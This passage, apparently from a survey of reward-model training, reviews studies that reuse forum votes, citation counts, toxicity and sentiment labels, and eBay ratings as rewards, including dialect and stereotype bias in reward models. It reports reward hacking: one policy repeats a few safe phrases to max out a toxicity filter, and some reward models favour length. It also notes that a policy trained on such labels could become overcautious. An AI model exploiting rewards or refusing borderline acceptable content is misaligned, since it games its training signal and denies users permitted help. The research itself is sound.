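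Accuracy then stayed about level on pairs where the longer answer won, while on pairs where the shorter answer won it kept rising by a similar amount with each doubling of the data. Longer answers win more often on Stack Exchange, so a model can reduce the loss quickly by favouring length. After that, most of the remaining loss comes from pairs where the shorter answer won, and the model can reduce it only by learning features that explain both groups.

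At first the models relied on length more than the voters did, but this reliance shrank as the data and the models grew. Singhal and colleagues had seen the initial over-reliance, when a slight preference for length in the labels came to dominate a reward model's scores. WorldPM suggests that some of that exaggeration comes from too little data or too small a model. More data can't remove whatever preference for length the voters actually have.

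The change also appeared in the outputs. Wang and colleagues used best-of-N sampling with 256 replies per prompt, and the replies that the reward models scored highest became shorter as training progressed. The largest model's top-scoring replies were shorter than those of the 7-billion-parameter model.

### Why subjective preference did not improve

The answer keys for the subjective tests came from LMArena visitors, trained annotators (the HelpSteer2 dataset) or GPT-4. Wang and colleagues suspect that style partly explains the lack of gains. If LMArena visitors and GPT-4 like long, heavily formatted replies, a reward model that stops rewarding length will score lower on tests based on their preferences, even as its judgment of content improves.

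To test this, the team fitted a formula that predicts each choice in the key from the difference in reward plus differences in length, headings, lists and bold type. This gives every reward model the same stylistic preferences, so any remaining difference should come from something else. The adjustment changed the results considerably for LMArena and GPT-4, and the change was greater for larger models and longer training, as the explanation predicts. After the adjustment, the largest model generally did better than the middle-sized one, except on GPT-4's labels.

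Results on two AI-judged chat benchmarks suggest the same thing. Replies chosen by the 72-billion-parameter reward model kept improving on Arena Hard until the model had seen 10 million training pairs, but peaked on Alpaca Eval at 0.6 million. Arena Hard's judging prompt includes an instruction to value concise replies, which Alpaca Eval's lacks. However, Arena Hard's prompt also instructs the judge to work out its own answer first, so its scores may depend more on correctness.

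Style can't fully explain why more votes didn't help. The style adjustment hardly changed the results on HelpSteer2, so style mattered little there, yet more votes still brought no improvement. On the other two keys, more training data didn't help even after the adjustment. Wang and colleagues call this an open question and suspect that forum votes conflict with the subjective tests in other ways.

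A broader explanation is that forum voters want different things from the people and models who made the keys. A programmer on Stack Overflow wants code that runs, and may not care whether the answer is friendly. An LMArena visitor comparing two chatbots may care about tone and dislike refusals. Training on more votes would then teach the reward model what the groups have in common, chiefly correctness, but also forum customs that the other groups don't share. This predicts the pattern in the results, including HelpSteer2. Qwen's model documentation, *WorldPM-72B*, gives a similar account, describing a subjective score as an average over many dimensions, some of which improve with more votes while others get worse. Style would then be one of those dimensions, and the easiest to measure.

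The test labels also contain mistakes. One LMArena question asked whether a + c must divide b + d whenever a divides b and c divides d. The answer is no, since 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9 but 5 does not divide 13. The visitor voted for a reply that claimed to prove the false statement, while WorldPM scored the correct reply higher. Errors like this limit the score any reward model can reach, but WorldPM's models had not reached that limit. A model trained on 800,000 pairs from a mixture of preference datasets agreed with LMArena visitors 65.5% of the time, compared with about 63% for a model of the same size trained on 2 million Stack Exchange pairs.

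Wang and colleagues found more evidence that votes reflect real differences in taste. They took the Stack Exchange pairs where an existing reward model disagreed with the voters and trained new models on the voters' choices. The new models agreed with RewardBench's answer key only 16% to 20% of the time, so they had learned to consistently prefer the opposite answers. The researchers conclude that developers should treat such votes as genuine preferences instead of noise.

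But random votes would have given the same result. If every voter had tossed a coin, the existing reward model would have scored the winning answer lower in about half of the pairs. Training on those pairs would teach the opposite of that model's preferences, even though the votes reflected no preferences. The same problem affects an experiment that kept only the Quora pairs where the existing model agreed with the voters. The RewardBench score rose from 69.0 to 85.4, but the filter may just have copied the existing model's preferences into the data.

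A better test would have Stack Exchange voters and LMArena visitors judge the same chatbot replies. If the two groups often chose differently even when the replies matched in length and formatting, the broader explanation would be right. Without that test, the broader explanation still fits the results better than style alone.

### After a round of purpose-made labels

Training on votes alone did not improve subjective scores, but it helped when followed by training on purpose-made labels. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned 72-billion-parameter models on datasets of different sizes, starting from either an ordinary language model or WorldPM. The table shows two of the datasets, with scores adjusted for style.

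| Benchmark | 7,000 expert pairs | Votes, then the same pairs | 800,000 mixed pairs | Votes, then the same pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (RM-Bench) | 60.8 | 69.3 | 72.2 | 73.5 |
| Mathematics (PPE) | 69.9 | 77.2 | 79.4 | 83.0 |
| LMArena votes | 64.8 | 66.7 | 68.1 | 68.9 |
| Safety (RewardBench) | 92.0 | 93.5 | 92.1 | 92.0 |

The votes helped most when purpose-made labels were scarce, as in 2021. They also raised agreement with LMArena visitors by about two points in the first comparison. A possible explanation is that the model had already learned from the votes to detect much of what those visitors care about, then learned from the expert pairs how much to weight each feature. Qwen recommends fine-tuning the model for a specific task before using it.

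The team also fitted two reward models to Alibaba's own preference data, one of them starting from WorldPM, and used each to train a policy with reinforcement learning. The policy trained with the WorldPM version scored higher on Alibaba's internal tests of coding (64.5 against 56.6), creative writing (78.1 against 73.5) and open-ended questions (71.4 against 70.3), but only slightly higher on Alpaca Eval (91.0 against 90.9). The internal tests follow Arena Hard's method, with a language model as the judge, so they don't show whether people noticed a difference.

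### Reddit votes on short stories

Votes on technical answers transfer partly because a working answer is useful to almost everyone. Fiction is a harder case because it has no correct answers. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used votes from r/WritingPrompts, a subreddit where members write stories in response to a prompt and readers vote on them.

The Stanford team kept stories with at least 10 upvotes and paired those whose vote counts differed by at least 25%. As in SHP, the winner had to be the later story. In the remaining pairs, the longer story won 65% of the time. The team sorted the pairs by difference in length and removed some until longer and shorter stories won equally often at every difference. This left 43,827 training pairs and a separate test set of 2,480 pairs posted from 2023 onwards.

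They then trained the same small model on less carefully prepared data. With 395,000 pairs and no rule about posting time, accuracy on the test set levelled off at 65%. With 1.03 million pairs that followed the time rule but favoured longer stories, it reached 70%, and in most cases the model strongly preferred the longer story. Both did worse than a model trained on the carefully selected, corrected set, even though the larger of the two datasets had more than twenty times as many pairs.

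The comparison slightly favours the corrected data, because the test pairs went through the same corrections. A model that has learned to prefer long stories will lose points on a test where length doesn't help. Singhal and colleagues' held-out votes may have had the opposite bias. Neither test uses judgments from people who read two stories without seeing the votes.

The best trained reward models agreed with Reddit's voters on 78% of the test pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general-purpose language model at the time, agreed on 73% without special training, and small open models agreed on 56% to 60%. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that winning stories often had a twist, a clever punchline or surprising humour. Reddit voters' fondness for jokes may be what a developer wants in a model that writes comic fiction, even though it looks like a defect in answers to requests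 for advice.

The team also tested the reward model on new text. Two versions of GPT-4 wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and 46 crowd-workers in the US and UK compared the highest-scoring story with the lowest-scoring one. The workers generally preferred the higher-scoring story, so votes on human stories carried over to machine-written ones, unlike the technical votes in Rosset and colleagues' experiment. But the best and worst of 64 stories are easy to tell apart, and the comparison doesn't show whether the top story was better than a typical one.

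### Citation counts as a reward

Scientists cite papers to support a claim, credit a method or criticise a result. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) turned citation counts into a reward for proposing research ideas. They started with 2.1 million papers from the preprint site arXiv and paired papers from the same subfield that appeared at about the same time. They kept a pair only if the citation counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the larger count, so a pair with 100 and 80 citations would be excluded. This produced 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

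The reward model, Scientific Judge, is a language model that reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, reasons in writing, and predicts which paper has more citations. It was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one. In testing, the model saw each pair in both orders and had to choose correctly both times, so random guessing would score about 25%.

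| Test | 30-billion-parameter model before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers from the training period | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Peer reviewers' scores at ICLR, a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention (Altmetric score) | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations, biology papers from another site | 65.0% | 70.6% |

The first score is slightly above the 81.6% of GPT-5.4, a much stronger general model. The improvement also held for papers that appeared after the original language model's release, so it did not come only from memorized information about which papers had become famous.

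The researchers then trained a policy, Scientific Thinker, to read a paper's title and abstract and propose a title and abstract for a follow-up. It wrote eight proposals for each paper, and a 4-billion-parameter version of the judge compared all 28 pairs. Each proposal's reward was the share of its seven comparisons that it won. After training on 4,000 papers, the larger of two policies beat its untrained version 81.5% of the time, according to a majority vote of three leading language models.

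Tong and colleagues repeated the experiment with a judge that had never been trained on citations, and the resulting policy still won 73.0% of the time. Most of the improvement therefore came from optimising towards an ordinary language model's prediction of which idea would attract more citations, and a smaller part came from the citation data.

The evaluation also resembled the training, because the three language models received the same instructions as the judge, which were to pick the paper with the higher citation count. Their majority vote was right 84.4% of the time for real papers, but a real abstract describes completed work. A policy that writes abstracts for imaginary papers can claim any result. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the experiment shows only that the policy learned to write abstracts that look highly citable. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that this may not reflect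 the ideas' real potential.

### Merit or visibility

A paper can collect citations because it is good, its author is famous, its topic is fashionable or other papers already cite it. The judge isn't given the authors' names, but it could learn to recognise the topics that famous laboratories work on. Tong and colleagues therefore tested it on 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer scientist and came from the same subfield and quarter, and on 245 pairs with closely matched topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points, so author and topic alone don't explain what the judge learned.

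The remaining difference could reflect merit, or it could reflect a catchy title, a bold claim or free software. The peer-review test seems to support merit as the explanation, since reviewers are supposed to judge quality, but its pairs came from the top and bottom tenth of submissions, which are relatively easy to tell apart. The judge also got better at predicting online attention, which measures visibility.

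The two explanations predict different choices only when the better paper is not the one that received more attention. A useful test would collect pairs in which reviewers preferred one paper and later authors cited the other more, and check which one the judge picked. Without this test, it is unclear whether a policy trained on this reward would learn to propose important work or merely popular work. The researchers define potential impact as expected citations, so important and popular work would score the same on their measure.

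### What the successes share, and what a benchmark can certify

Votes and citations worked best where the people giving them wanted roughly what the developer wanted. Stack Exchange users upvote answers that solve the problem, and models trained on their votes got better at recognising correct answers. Readers of r/WritingPrompts vote for stories they enjoy, and crowd-workers mostly enjoyed the stories that the model scored highly. Carefully matching pairs helped with stories, although WorldPM did well without it, perhaps because it had hundreds of times as much data. The clearest benefit for a finished chatbot came when training ended with purpose-made labels.

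Most of these results rest mainly on benchmarks, and a benchmark score only measures agreement with whoever or whatever produced the answer key. If the key comes from checked answers, a high score is good evidence that the reward model can recognise correct answers, though it may still be relying on a shortcut. Wang and colleagues found that in one coding test, among the answers written by the model Claude 3 Haiku, the shorter answer was usually the correct one. A reward model that only preferred shorter answers would have appeared to judge code well, so they removed Claude 3 Haiku's answers from the test.

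When a benchmark's answer key comes from people's preferences, a high score shows that the reward model's preferences resemble those of one group of people. A reward model trained on Reddit votes scored higher than one trained on Quora votes on RewardBench (77 to 69), but lower on agreement with LMArena visitors (55 to 60). Agreeing with those visitors can even be a flaw. After training on LMArena votes, Movva and colleagues' reward model preferred unsafe replies.

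Borrowed labels are now also used to evaluate reward models. *EnGRICH* (2026) averages scores from seven benchmarks with equal weight, and one of them is LitBench, so a model's overall score depends partly on how well it predicts which stories r/WritingPrompts users upvote. The paper's training data also includes LitBench's training pairs, which come from the same subreddit. A higher LitBench score could therefore reflect better literary judgment or closer familiarity with what those users upvote, and the benchmark provides no way to distinguish the two.

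## Labelling and training experiments with sentiment, toxicity and moderation labels

People who upvote an answer usually mean to endorse it. Other labels are collected to describe or moderate text, by marking a review as positive, a comment as toxic or a post as breaking the rules. Developers have used such labels as rewards since at least 2019, mostly to make a language model more cheerful or less offensive.

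The worry that biased labels produce biased chatbots combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that the labels are biased, for example because annotators marked many harmless posts in African American English as offensive. The second is that a reward model trained on those labels inherits the bias, scoring harmless posts in that dialect below equally harmless posts in mainstream English. The third is that a policy optimised for that score amplifies the bias, dropping the dialect from its writing almost completely although annotators objected to only a minority of the posts.

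### Describing an item and judging it

Annotators who label toxicity often answer a descriptive question, such as whether a comment contains an insult. A developer who uses their labels as a reward treats them as judgements of whether the comment is acceptable. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people answer the two questions the same way.

The researchers invented four sets of rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a building's rules about dogs and a forum's comment guidelines. Each set banned three features, such as obscene language in a comment or a high sugar content in a meal. Some participants labelled whether each feature was present in an image or comment without seeing the rules, and the researchers counted a violation whenever a participant found at least one. Other participants read the rules and said whether the image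 or comment broke them. Each setting had 2,000 images or comments, and 20 people labelled each one under each method.

Describing the items produced more violation labels in every setting, although the methods should agree because the rules ban only the three features. The difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothes and comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. It was statistically significant for 38% of individual meals, and for 63% of the meals whose features people disagreed about. It was significant for only 3.5% of comments, the setting closest to real moderation.

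The experiments did not support several obvious explanations for the gap. Telling the describers what the items were for, such as clothes for an office, did not close it. Asking whether an item complied with the rule, instead of whether it broke it, made no significant difference, and neither did asking for the verdict before or after the reasons. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer could harm someone. If a judge wrongly calls a medium-sized dog "large", the owner may lose a flat, whereas the same mistake by a describer is only a small factual error.

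The researchers then trained classifiers on each kind of label and tested them against people's verdicts. The classifiers trained on descriptions were less accurate and more often flagged violations where people saw none. The average loss of accuracy was as large as the loss from corrupting 20–40% of the training labels or discarding 50–95% of the data. In *Study*, a news release from MIT's medical engineering institute (IMES), senior author Marzyeh Ghassemi calls this worse than ordinary label bias, because the models don't even reproduce the biased judgments that people make.

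Nobody used these classifiers as rewards, but they are the most direct evidence on reusing a label for a different judgment. A policy trained with such a classifier as its reward would probably be too cautious, avoiding borderline content that people would allow. Balagopalan and colleagues give a real example of such reuse. They say Perspective API, a widely used service that scores comments for toxicity, relies on factual labels to enforce rules against toxic content.

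### Who finds a post offensive

Labels depend on who is asked, even when everyone answers the same question. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism, then fill in questionnaires about their beliefs. Five posts expressed anti-Black views, five were harmless and written in African American English, and five contained swearing that targeted nobody.

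The table shows how strongly each belief correlated with rating the anti-Black posts as racist. A correlation of 1 or −1 would mean the belief predicted the ratings perfectly, and 0 would mean it did not help predict them.

| Annotator's attitude | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Hate speech harms its targets | +0.53 |
| Concern for other people's welfare | +0.44 |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 |
| Offensive speech should be free | −0.47 |
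| Racist beliefs | −0.57 |

Racist beliefs alone account for about a third of the variation between annotators (0.57 squared). The annotator's race mattered less. Black participants rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and white participants rated them 3.59.

Conservative annotators and those with racist beliefs were also more likely to rate African American English as toxic. In a dataset with many such annotators, toxicity ratings would therefore be too low for racist posts and too high for harmless ones. This study used only fifteen posts, but Sap and colleagues found similar associations for anti-Black posts in a second study, where 173 people rated 571 posts. Six people rated each post, as in a typical toxicity dataset.

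Averaging the ratings for each post hides disagreement between annotators. Sap and colleagues compared Perspective's scores with ratings from different groups and found that, on anti-Black posts, the scores matched the ratings of annotators with racist beliefs better than those of other annotators. This suggests that a classifier can inherit one group's view, but doesn't prove it, because Sap and colleagues did not trace the scores back to the people who labelled Perspective's training data. A classifier that relies on swearwords and slurs could also underrate politely worded racism, even if none of its annotators were racist.

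### What a removal record leaves out

A platform's record of removed posts seems a better source because it contains verdicts from moderators who had the rules in mind, but it covers only posts that reached them. A post enters the record if it appears to break a rule in force at the time, a reader or an automatic filter flags it, and a moderator has time to read it and agrees. The record leaves out abuse that nobody reported, including abuse in private groups where every reader approved of it.

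Here is an invented forum with three kinds of comment.

| Out of 100 comments | Abuse with swearing | Politely worded abuse | Harmless swearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers report | 60 | 10 | 20 |
| Moderators remove | 50 | 8 | 10 |

These moderators are fairly careful. They remove at least four fifths of the reported abuse and clear half of the harmless comments that readers report. But a classifier trained on the moderation record would predict an 8% chance of removal for polite abuse and 10% for harmless swearing, so the abuse would earn a slightly higher reward. The error comes from how readily readers report each kind of comment, just as copy rates in an earlier example depended on how readily users copied.

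Workload also distorts moderation labels. If reports double overnight and the number of moderators doesn't, moderators leave up borderline posts that they would have removed a day earlier. A developer who pools records from several communities also mixes their rules, so the same joke may count as a violation in one community and as normal conversation in another. A removal record usually contains no acceptable version of the post for comparison, whereas the repaired Wikipedia vandalism that Askell and colleagues used for training includes each text before and after the repair.

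### Two ways to train a cheerful policy

Sentiment labels offer a cleaner test of reuse, because *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) compared a borrowed label with a purpose-made one on the same task. The OpenAI team wanted a version of GPT-2, a model far weaker than any current chatbot, to continue passages from novels in a positive and happy way.

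For one policy, they trained a classifier on Amazon reviews to predict whether a review was positive or negative. Its reward was the log-odds of "positive":

reward = ln(P(positive) / P(negative))

A continuation earns a reward of 2.2 if the classifier gives it a 90% probability of being positive, and 6.9 if the probability is 99.9%. The policy can therefore keep gaining reward by making a cheerful sentence sound more and more like a glowing review. A penalty for drifting from the original model limited this. The researchers included the penalty because they expected incoherent text without it.

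For the other policy, people read a passage with four possible continuations and picked the most positive and happy one. The team trained a reward model on 5,000 of these choices and optimised the policy against it. Given a scene in which visitors approach a police counter, the policy described constables who smiled and looked pleased to see them.

The researchers then asked people to compare outputs for 1,024 passages, with three judges for each.

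| Comparison | Purpose-made policy preferred |
|---|---|
| Against the policy trained on review sentiment | 77% |
| Against the model before reinforcement learning | 88% |
| Against a policy trained on 20,000 choices | 48% |

Five thousand choices were enough to clearly beat the review classifier, and another 15,000 brought no visible gain. The classifier probably did worse because positive reviews and happy stories have little in common. A reviewer can praise a novel in which everyone dies, and a phrase like "arrived on time, works perfectly" is positive in a kettle review but would be out of place in a story.

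One weakness of the comparison is that the judges came from the same labelling company as the people whose choices trained the winning policy. Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "perilous" because a policy may learn the labellers' quirks. On the four-way sentiment task, the researchers picked the same continuation as the company's labellers only 38% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. They also did not report a direct comparison between the sentiment policy and the untrained model, so training on the review labels may still have been better than no training.

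Sentiment rewards remained in use mainly for testing training methods. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In one experiment, it treated a ready-made sentiment classifier as the true reward for continuing film reviews. The classifier compared four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, giving six pairs per opening and 150,000 in total. The label is correct by definition in such an experiment, so the results can show how well a training method optimises a reward, but not whether readers want the text it produces.

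### Optimising against a toxicity filter

Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) used both a toxicity filter and upvotes as rewards in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*. They trained a small version of GPT-2 on 4 million Reddit comments. OpenAI's toxicity filter gave each comment 0 if harmless, −5 if moderately toxic and −10 if toxic.

Their method is a form of reinforcement learning that trains only on stored comments. A second network learns to predict, at each word, how much reward the finished comment will receive. When the policy generates text, it multiplies the ordinary probability of each possible next word by e^(β × advantage), where the advantage is how much better that word is than the average continuation. A larger β makes the policy optimise the reward more strongly, as in Shapira and colleagues' analysis of optimisation.

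The table compares two settings of β with ordinary training on all the comments and with ordinary training on only those that passed the filter. The human ratings come from a small study with 41 participants.

| Training | Average filter score | People rated toxic | Variety (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comments | −3.51 | 27% | 138 |
| Harmless comments only | −0.74 | 8% | 81 |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 4 | −0.47 | 2% | 151 |
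| Reinforcement learning, β = 32 | 0.00 | 0% | 2 |

Reinforcement learning reduced toxicity according to both the filter and human readers. But the policy that scored perfectly lost almost all variety in its replies. Entropy measures how unpredictable the replies are, and a value of 2 is like choosing evenly between about seven replies (e² ≈ 7.4). When participants compared sets of five comments, they judged the β = 4 set more diverse in 282 of 289 cases. The filter never penalises a dull comment, so a policy can get the maximum score by repeating a few safe phrases. The milder setting avoided this and still produced less toxic comments than ordinary training on harmless comments.

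Snell and colleagues also tested the effect of random label errors. They relabelled each moderately toxic comment as either harmless or highly toxic, with equal probability. Ordinary training on "harmless" comments got worse, falling from −0.74 to −1.61, because half of the moderately toxic comments were now in its training data. Reinforcement learning still reached 0.00. It could learn that such comments were risky on average, even though each label was unreliable. Systematic errors, such as consistently marking a dialect as toxic, would remain.

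The upvote reward was 10 for a comment with a positive score and 0 for any other comment. A separate model, trained on other Reddit comments, predicted this reward for new text. The policy trained on its predictions earned the maximum of 10, but the toxicity filter scored its comments at −5 with no variation. Under such strong optimisation, the policy wrote nearly the same reply every time, so a single phrase that the filter penalised may explain the result. The policy trained to avoid toxicity scored 9.07 on predicted upvotes, compared with 4.87 for ordinary training on all comments, which is evidence against a general conflict between the two rewards.

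Human raters could not reliably judge whether a comment would gain upvotes, because many comments were as short as "Yes" or "Thank you" and the raters lacked the surrounding conversation and familiarity with the subreddit. The upvote result therefore depends on one model's predictions about text generated by another.

### How a dialect could disappear

We can use the formula for optimisation to predict the effect on dialects, which Snell and colleagues did not measure. Suppose a policy writes 20% of its comments in African American English, all of them harmless. Annotators wrongly mark as toxic 15% of harmless comments in the dialect and 5% of those in mainstream English.

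If the filter reproduces each annotator's mistakes exactly and the policy drops whatever the filter flags, the dialect's share falls only from 20% to 18%. Most comments in the dialect pass, so the policy can keep writing them.

A trained reward model may be unable to predict which harmless comments the annotators would flag. It may learn only that comments in the dialect are more likely to be flagged, and lower the score of all of them. The log-odds of "harmless" would then be 1.73 for the dialect and 2.94 for mainstream English, a gap of 1.21. With β = 1, optimisation cuts the dialect's share of the policy's output to about 7%, and with β = 3 to less than 1%, even though annotators accepted 85% of the comments in the dialect.

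Two studies from 2021 measured losses of this kind with earlier methods, which mostly filtered a language model's training data or steered its choice of words with a toxicity classifier. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu et al.) found that detoxified models became worse at handling African American English and text that mentions minority groups. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl et al.) found that lowering toxicity scores reduced a model's coverage of text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects. Both studies found side effects on the policy, but neither shows how large those effects would be after reinforcement learning against a reward model.

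### Dialect in later reward models

Reward models for chatbots learn mainly from preference pairs, but they may still penalise dialect. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 popular reward models on the 1,843 RewardBench pairs that were not about programming. They used a rule-based program to convert both the prompts and the replies into African American English. The conversion should preserve meaning, so the better reply in each pair should remain the better one.

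All 17 reward models became less accurate, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One reward model scored a refusal higher than the reply "1234" when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but scored "1234" higher when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

The reward models also scored replies converted into African American English lower than the originals, even when the prompt was in that dialect. A policy trained on these scores would learn to answer speakers of the dialect in mainstream English. Speakers may not object to this, since Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers rated a chatbot that used their dialect as less trustworthy than one that used mainstream English.

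Results on text that people had written were much less clear. For 2,365 such texts, mostly tweets, and their mainstream translations, six reward models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the original higher, and two showed no significant difference. Tweets have no prompt and don't resemble chatbot replies, so they are a poor match for what reward models normally score. But some of the penalty on the converted text may be for awkward writing, because students who speak the dialect rated one conversion program's output only 3 out of 5 for naturalness when its designers tested it.

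Mire and colleagues found little African American English in the reward models' training data, and they suggest that this partly explains the drop in accuracy. A reward model can perform badly on a dialect because annotators disliked it or because it rarely appeared in the training data. Correcting prejudiced labels would not help in the second case, but adding examples might.

### Stereotypes in 27 reward models

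Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested a wider range of social judgments. Their 27 models included 16 dedicated reward models and 11 language models trained on preferences, whose probabilities can serve as scores. They examined five strong reward models in detail. All five date from 2024, but two were still the most downloaded reward models in the group in July 2026.

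The five models chose the safe reply over the unsafe one 84% to 92% of the time. Four of them did worst on prompts about discrimination, with accuracy between 76% and 86%. The models also identified the more moral of two actions in a short story 88% to 95% of the time, without a stated moral rule. These models therefore rarely make gross errors in telling acceptable from unacceptable behaviour.

The results for stereotypes were different. The researchers gave each reward model a short context with two continuations, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. Their figures imply that Skywork-8B scored the stereotypical continuation higher in the following shares of pairs.

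| Type of stereotype | Stereotype scored higher |
|---|---|
| Gender | 64% |
| Occupation | 58% |
| Race | 43% |
| Religion (only 78 pairs) | 40% |
| All pairs | 51% |

A developer who read only the last row would think the model was neutral. The larger group showed the same tendency. Of the 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and 12 favoured occupational ones, and none leaned significantly the other way on either. On race, seven favoured the stereotype and seven avoided it.

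Different tests of the same bias also gave conflicting results. The reward model ArmoRM-8B showed almost no preference between sentences that differed only in whether they called a worker "he" or "she". In the continuation test, however, it preferred gender stereotypes more strongly than the other four models did.

A reward model that avoids stereotypes can also favour irrelevant text. Four of the five models preferred a stereotypical sentence that fitted the context to an irrelevant one in 87% to 95% of pairs, which is reasonable if the task is to continue a text. InternLM2-7B, the model that avoided stereotypes most, preferred the irrelevant sentence in 56% of pairs. If a developer used it for best-of-N sampling, it might select off-topic replies. But when Ghazaryan and Dönmez changed the prompt to ask explicitly for a continuation, InternLM2-7B behaved much like the others, and its overall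 preference against stereotypes disappeared.

The wording of the prompt had an even larger effect on a test of common-sense ethics. The 70-billion-parameter model INF-ORM-70B chose the acceptable action in 39% of properly matched pairs under the original format and in almost 100% when the prompt stated the task, so a low score on such a benchmark can reflect a badly worded prompt.

The researchers could infer little about a reward model's gender bias from a high RewardBench score. Models with higher scores avoided racial and religious stereotypes more often, but mostly because families of reward models built on different language models differed from one another. Within a family, the relationship disappeared. The underlying language model, trained on huge amounts of ordinary text, may therefore influence bias more than the preference labels do.

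Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found another pattern that reward models share. Elle had seven of them score the possible answers to 493 questions from US opinion surveys, then compared the scores with the answers of 60 demographic groups. How closely the scores matched people's answers overall depended mostly on the model, but the ranking of groups from best to worst matched was largely similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The closest matches were with people from the American South and people with less formal education.

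That ranking does not fit the simple explanation that reward models copy the opinions of well-educated technology workers. It also doesn't show where the opinions came from. Neither Elle nor Ghazaryan and Dönmez retrained a reward model on different labels, and Ghazaryan and Dönmez say they did not test the effect on a trained policy.

### Which claims hold for which labels

The evidence is strongest for faults in the labels and weakest for amplification by a policy. In the table, "untested" means not tested in the experiments described above.

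| Label | Is the label biased or mismatched? | Does the reward model inherit the fault? | Does the policy amplify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review sentiment | Probably mismatched with happy fiction | Plausible, but untested separately | Untested; people preferred the purpose-made policy |
| Toxicity ratings | Yes, they vary with annotators' beliefs and with dialect | Suggested by Perspective's scores | Detoxification harmed dialects; amplification by reinforcement learning untested |
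| Descriptions used as verdicts | Yes, they find too many violations | Yes, in classifiers | Untested |
| Removal records | Expected, because they omit unreported abuse | Untested | Untested |

The loss of variety in Snell and colleagues' experiment shows that a policy can exploit what a toxicity filter fails to reward. A perfectly unbiased filter would have had the same weakness, so the result doesn't fill the gap in the last column.

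One way to test inheritance is to change the labels and keep everything else fixed, as Movva and colleagues did when they flipped 1,000 votes against refusals. A developer could ask speakers of African American English to relabel the posts in a toxicity dataset, then train two reward models from the same language model, one on the old labels and one on the new. If only the first penalised the dialect, the labels would be the cause. If both did, the more likely cause would be the language model or a shortage of examples. The developer could then train a policy against each reward model at several values of β to see whether the dialect's share of the output falls faster than expected from the annotators' error rate.

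## Trials with star ratings, ad clicks and accepted code

A company with a product in use can collect labels on the outputs it wants to improve. Shoppers on eBay rate machine-translated listings, Facebook users click on some ads and scroll past others, and programmers keep or delete the code an assistant suggests. The company can also test the trained policy on its customers, which nobody did in the toxicity and sentiment experiments. But much of the evidence comes from companies reporting on their own products, and the behaviour they reward may suit the companies and their paying customers better than it suits other people.

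### Stars and search words on eBay

eBay uses machine translation to show English product titles to Spanish-speaking shoppers. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, tested two kinds of feedback on these translations. Shoppers gave one kind deliberately and left the other behind while searching. Kreutzer did the work as an intern at the company.

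Shoppers gave deliberate feedback through star ratings. When they moved the mouse over a translated title, they saw the English original and five stars, with a request to rate the translation. They rated 69,412 titles and gave more than half of them five stars, similar to the skew toward high ratings on Amazon. Three bilingual experts then rated 1,000 of the titles, and their average ratings did not correlate with the shoppers' (−0.05). Shoppers may have been rating the photograph, the product or the whole transaction instead of the translation.

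The experts' ratings are also an imperfect standard, since the experts barely agreed with one another. They gave an average of 4.66 stars to a translated title for bean seeds that shoppers had given one star. The shoppers had reason to rate it low, because the translation left "Bean Bush" in English and scrambled the names of two varieties.

The researchers trained a translation model in several ways and measured BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a reference translation.

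| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.4 |
| Star ratings as reward | 28.2 |
| Randomised ratings as reward | 28.2 |
| Imitating five-star translations | 34.4 |
| Imitating a random selection of the same size | 34.2 |
| Imitating all the rated translations | 34.5 |

Real ratings worked no better than random ones. The gain in the last three rows came from copying the site's existing translations, which helped because the starting model had never trained on product titles. In another run, the team fitted a reward model to the star ratings and trained the translation model to maximize its predictions. The predicted rating rose, but the translations needed more corrections than before, because the reward model overrated translations with serious mistakes.

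The second kind of feedback came from searches. A shopper types a query in Spanish, and eBay translates it into English to find products, then translates the products' titles back into Spanish. If the shopper clicks on a title, the log links that title to the query. Kreutzer and colleagues rewarded the model for each word in its translation that matched the query. For example, someone looking for a bicycle lock had typed "candado", but the title on the site used "cerradura", another word for a lock, so the reward was higher for a translation that used "candado".

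After this training, translated titles contained 68% of the words in shoppers' queries, compared with 63% after imitation alone and 46% for the starting model. BLEU barely changed (34.5 against 34.4), so the model had mostly learned shoppers' vocabulary. The team had to combine the reward with imitation because a model trained on the reward alone would have learned to write only query words.

A search query is more specific than a star rating because it identifies a particular word, while a rating combines several possible complaints into one number. Shoppers also have good reason to choose that word carefully, because they want to find the product. The label is therefore close to eBay's goal of helping people find listings, although a title can match a query and still misdescribe the product. The tests used stored data, so they don't show whether shoppers found or bought more.

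### Reviews as reference answers

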